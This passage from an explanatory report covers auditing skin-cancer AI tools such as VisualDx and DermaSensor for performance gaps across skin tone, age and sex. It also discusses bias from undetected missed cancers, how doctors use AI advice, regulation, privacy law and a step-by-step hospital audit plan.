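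They concluded that VisualDx was biased towards lighter skin, with significantly higher sensitivity for all but three conditions. Adding up their own table gives a different picture:

| Correct condition | Types I–III | Types IV–VI | Darkened by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 112 of 160 | 113 of 160 | 76 of 160 |
| In the first three | 145 of 160 | 142 of 160 | 127 of 160 |

When only its first diagnosis was counted, VisualDx did better on lighter skin for five conditions, better on darker skin for five, and equally well on both for six. The largest difference was for acanthosis nigricans, a darkening of skin folds, which it recognised in nine of ten cases on darker skin and three of ten on lighter skin. It recognised atopic dermatitis in six of ten cases on lighter skin and one of ten on darker skin. A standard test on those ten pairs gives a p-value of 0.06, but the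 published figure is less than 0.001.

The totals agree with an earlier study that VisualDx cites, in which the tool's accuracy was 70% on lighter skin and 68% on darker skin. They do not prove that the tool is fair because, as Cirone and colleagues note, the melanomas on darker skin were more advanced, which made them easier to recognise. The large drop on the darkened photographs is a clearer result, and a reason not to use such pictures as stand-ins for patients with dark skin.

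The audits differ in which comparisons they allow:

| Audit | Test material | Age | Sex | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten phone apps | 193 patients, 20 melanomas | No figures in the news reports | No figures in the news reports | No figures in the news reports |
| Four phone apps | 102 images, 51 cancers | Not available | Not available | Three groups, 17 cancers each |
| Quantus Skin | 55 melanomas, 177 moles | Recorded, but no accuracy by age | Recorded, but no accuracy by sex | Impossible, all patients white |
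| VisualDx | 320 unaltered photographs | Not available | Not available | Two groups, ten images per condition |

### DermaSensor, a device with public subgroup data

DermaSensor is an American handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. Its probe shines white light into the lesion and measures the light that scatters back, rather than taking a photograph. The software then outputs "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024), a copy of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary, shows how much a regulator can make public.

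The summary breaks down the training data by age, sex and skin type. Of 1,067 patients, eight had type V skin and three had type VI. Skin type was unknown for 367 and sex for 378. The data used to tune the algorithm included more patients with these skin types, 54 with type V and 16 with type VI.

The main trial covered 1,579 lesions that primary care doctors had decided to biopsy, 224 of them cancers. DermaSensor, the manufacturer, reports a sensitivity of 95.5% for the device and 83.0% for the doctors. CancerNetwork (2024) reports that the device had a sensitivity of 96% and an AUC of 0.779 on skin types I to III, and a sensitivity of 92% and an AUC of 0.764 on types IV to VI. There were only 48 cancers on types IV to VI, so the 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity is about 80% to 97%.

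The small gap is less reassuring than it looks because the device's specificity was only 20.7%, meaning it flagged almost four in five harmless lesions. A device that flagged four in five lesions at random would find about 80% of the cancers in every group and show no gap. The AUCs are a better comparison, and they are close, but the second AUC is based on 48 cancers and has a margin of error of about 0.08.

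Most skin cancers are not melanomas, so the combined figure also provides little information about the device's performance on melanoma, the most dangerous of them. In its summary, the FDA acknowledges that there are fewer data on melanoma in skin types IV to VI. It tells doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer patients with these skin types who have a suspicious pigmented lesion. The FDA also required the manufacturer to test the device further after approval, including in groups that had few melanomas in the trials.

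### Cancers that nobody finds

Every lesion in the DermaSensor trial had a biopsy, so every result could be checked. But the trial did not include cancers that doctors did not suspect. Missed cancers are even harder to find in daily use, because patients with a negative result often have no further examination.

Suppose two groups have 50 cancers each, and a tool finds 40 in both. Its true sensitivity is 80% in each group. Patients in group A see doctors often, and later care finds eight of the ten missed cancers. Patients in group B rarely do, and later care finds two. An auditor who counts the known cancers gets these results:

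| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool found | 40 | 40 |
| Missed cancers that came to light | 8 | 2 |
| Missed cancers still unknown | 2 | 8 |
| Measured sensitivity | 40/48 = 83% | 40/42 = 95% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 80% |

The group with worse follow-up looks better served. If S is the true sensitivity and f is the share of missed cancers that later care finds, then:

measured sensitivity = S / (S + f × (1 − S))

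The measured value is correct when f is 1, but it is 100% when f is 0, however many cancers the tool misses. A larger audit does not correct this error. With ten times as many patients, the false 12-point gap would remain and become highly statistically significant.

An auditor who knows f can correct the result by dividing the missed cancers that came to light by f. For group B, the answer depends heavily on this number:

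| Assumed share of missed cancers found later in group B | Estimated missed cancers | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 95% |
| 50% | 4 | 91% |
| 20% | 10 | 80% |
| 10% | 20 | 67% |

Nobody knows f exactly, but an auditor can look for signs that it differs between groups, for example by comparing the share of cleared patients in each group who had any skin examination in the following year. This is only a rough guide, since patients whose lesions grow are more likely to come back. A cancer registry can add diagnoses made at other hospitals, but not cancers that no doctor has diagnosed.

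The direct way to remove the bias is to examine a random sample of the cleared patients. Suppose the tool cleared 650 patients in group B, including the ten with missed cancers. If dermatologists examine a random 200 of them and find three cancers, the estimate for all 650 is 3 × 650/200, or about ten, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. However, the 95% interval for the number of missed cancers runs from about 3 to 28, and the interval for sensitivity from 59% to 92%. Because missed cancers are rare, a precise estimate requires many examinations.

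An auditor with no information on cleared patients can still compare positive predictive values between groups, because flagged patients usually get a biopsy. A lower value in one group means that its members have more unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, but the comparison does not measure how many cancers the tool misses.

### What clinicians and families do with the advice

A tool that is equally accurate in every group can still widen a gap between groups if doctors use its advice differently from one group to another. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. They asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. The study used 364 images of 46 diseases. Without help, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the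 primary care physicians 19%. Both were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

Advice from a classifier raised the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than a third, but it also widened the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin. The researchers had built the classifier to perform similarly on both, so the widening probably came from how these doctors used its suggestions.

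A small difference in how much a doctor trusts a classifier could create an accuracy gap between skin tones, even if the doctor and the classifier are each equally accurate for both groups. Suppose the doctor is right in 20% of cases in each group and the classifier is right in 50%, independently of the doctor. The classifier is then right and the doctor wrong in 40% of cases. If the doctor accepts the correct suggestion in 60% of those cases for light skin and 45% for dark skin, accuracy rises by 24 points for light skin and 18 for dark skin, which leaves a six-point gap. This calculation ignores cases in which bad advice misleads the doctor.

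DermaSensor's reader studies also measured doctors' performance with and without the tool. When primary care physicians saw its result, their sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4% in one study, and from 80.5% to 86.3% in another on pigmented lesions. A statistical test found that their AUC with the device was not worse by more than a set margin. Some of the gain in sensitivity may have come from referring more patients, which raises sensitivity even if the doctor has learned nothing about the lesion.

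Most newer studies compare AI with doctors instead of observing doctors who use it. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on one such comparison, with 652 physicians and 1,117 cases. PanDerm, a pretrained dermatology model, was right in 72.2% of cases using only dermoscopic images. Physicians with less than a year of dermoscopy experience were right in 59.1%, and those with more than ten years in 74.2%. A version of PanDerm that also received clinical photographs and patient data was right in only 66.3%. Less experienced doctors have the most to gain from AI advice, but the comparison does not show whether they would follow it when it is right, or whether they would follow it equally for all patients.

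Families who use a tool at home have no doctor to correct its mistakes. AEQUITAS, the project behind the Bologna study, analysed the risk of false reassurance, in which a family doesn't seek care because the tool wrongly classified a condition as harmless. The harm depends on what the family would have done otherwise. Suppose a tool misses four sick children in each of two groups, with identical error rates. If half the families in the first group see a doctor anyway and none in the second do, two children go untreated in the first group and four in the second. An audit of a home tool should therefore ask users what they did after the result, and include people who never contacted a clinic.

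### What regulators require

The rules depend on what the manufacturer says the tool is for. A tool marketed as detecting cancer is normally a medical device, while an app that offers general information about skin may not be.

In the United States, an FDA order (2026) that took effect on 24 April 2026 covers software-aided devices that help physicians trained in skin cancer to diagnose lesions. The order moved two older types, optical melanoma detectors and electrical impedance spectrometers, from class III, the strictest class, to class II. A manufacturer of a class II device usually has to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and to meet special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device.

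The FDA's general guidance recommends that manufacturers analyse clinical results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and a draft from January 2025 recommends providing subgroup results for AI devices. Manufacturers do not have to follow guidance, but they must meet conditions the FDA places on a specific device, such as the further testing it required of DermaSensor.

EU Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices requires manufacturers to have clinical evidence for the patients a device is intended for, and to keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale. It sets no maximum fairness gap. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for devices that need an outside body's approval, which include most diagnostic software. Their manufacturers must use sufficiently representative data, look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and, where appropriate, state the performance for specific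 groups in the instructions.

The original text of the AI Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and a separate proposal a month later would apply the duties to medical devices less directly. Manufacturers and clinics should check which version is in force.

Great Britain has its own device regulations, with stricter duties to monitor devices on the market since June 2025, but they do not set a maximum performance gap between patient groups either. Decisions about use in the National Health Service can add conditions. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin. Public bodies also have a legal duty to consider how their decisions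 affect equality, so a hospital that buys a tool cannot leave fairness entirely to the manufacturer.

### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

To compare groups, an auditor must know which patients belong to each, and privacy law restricts some of this information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to health data and data that reveal ethnic origin, but not to age and sex alone. It does not list skin tone, although skin tone can suggest ethnic origin, and a photograph of a patient's disease is health data in any case. Auditors can use specially protected data with the patient's explicit consent, or for research under the conditions in EU or national law.

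The AI Act also allows manufacturers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, delete them when they are no longer needed, and keep other parties from seeing them. Because of this last condition, the permission helps manufacturers check their own tools but is of little use to outside auditors.

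British law allows organisations to use data on ethnic origin and health to monitor whether groups are treated equally, as long as they do not use the data to make decisions about individual patients. In the United States, a hospital may generally use its own records to assess the quality of its care. An outside auditor usually needs a contract with the hospital, the patients' permission or data without identifiers. The standard list of identifiers to remove includes full-face photographs and exact ages over 89, so an anonymised dataset may lack many facial lesions and detail on the very old.

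The STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group published in December 2024, cover how to document and use datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations. Under the recommendations, dataset creators should describe who is in the data, who is missing and why, and how they recorded personal attributes. Developers and other users should name in advance the groups at risk of worse results, measure performance in those groups and report where the data are insufficient. The recommendations are voluntary, but a hospital can make them a condition of purchase. A contract could also give outside auditors access and require notice of every software update. Civio's investigation suggests that a hospital should settle these terms before it pays.

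### A plan for an audit

The following plan is for a hospital that uses a classifier to decide which suspicious lesions a dermatologist sees first.

1. **Question.** Name the tool, its version, the threshold and the decision it affects. Set a minimum for every group, for example: "Does version 3.1 flag at least 85% of skin cancers in men and women, in patients under and over 65, and in lighter and darker skin?"
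2. **Sample.** Include consecutive patients, count each patient once, and recruit more from small groups at the same clinics. Record age, sex and skin tone at the visit. Keep cases in which the tool rejected the photograph or gave an error. Freeze the software version, or analyse each version separately.
3. **Outcome.** Use biopsy results for flagged lesions where possible. Have dermatologists who do not know the tool's answer examine a random sample of the cleared patients in every group. Link all patients to the cancer registry for the same length of time, such as two years, and record how many in each group are lost to follow-up.
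4. **Analysis.** Weight the sampled patients to represent everyone the tool cleared, and give each group's counts and intervals. Recalculate the gap under different assumptions about undiscovered cancers. Then compare the doctor's decision before and after seeing the tool's answer, separately for each group.
5. **Action.** Agree before the audit who must act on each finding, and by when. Publish the results even if they are inconclusive.

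| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| A group's whole interval is below the minimum | Stop using the tool to delay or deny these patients an appointment, and report the problem to the manufacturer and regulator |
| The interval includes the minimum | Have a doctor review every cleared patient in that group while the hospital collects more cases |
| The conclusion changes with the assumed number of undiscovered cancers | Examine more cleared patients before judging the tool |
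| The tool is equally accurate, but doctors reject its correct advice more often in one group | Change the training or the way the tool presents its answer, then measure again |
| The manufacturer updates the software | Run the new version on stored images first, then repeat the audit in current patients |

Suppose the audit finds that the tool flagged 60 of an estimated 100 cancers in patients over 65, a sensitivity of 60%, with an interval of 48% to 71% that includes the uncertainty from sampling cleared patients. The hospital should then send lesions in this age group straight to a dermatologist. It should also recall the older patients the tool has already cleared, because some of the 40 missed cancers may still be undiagnosed.
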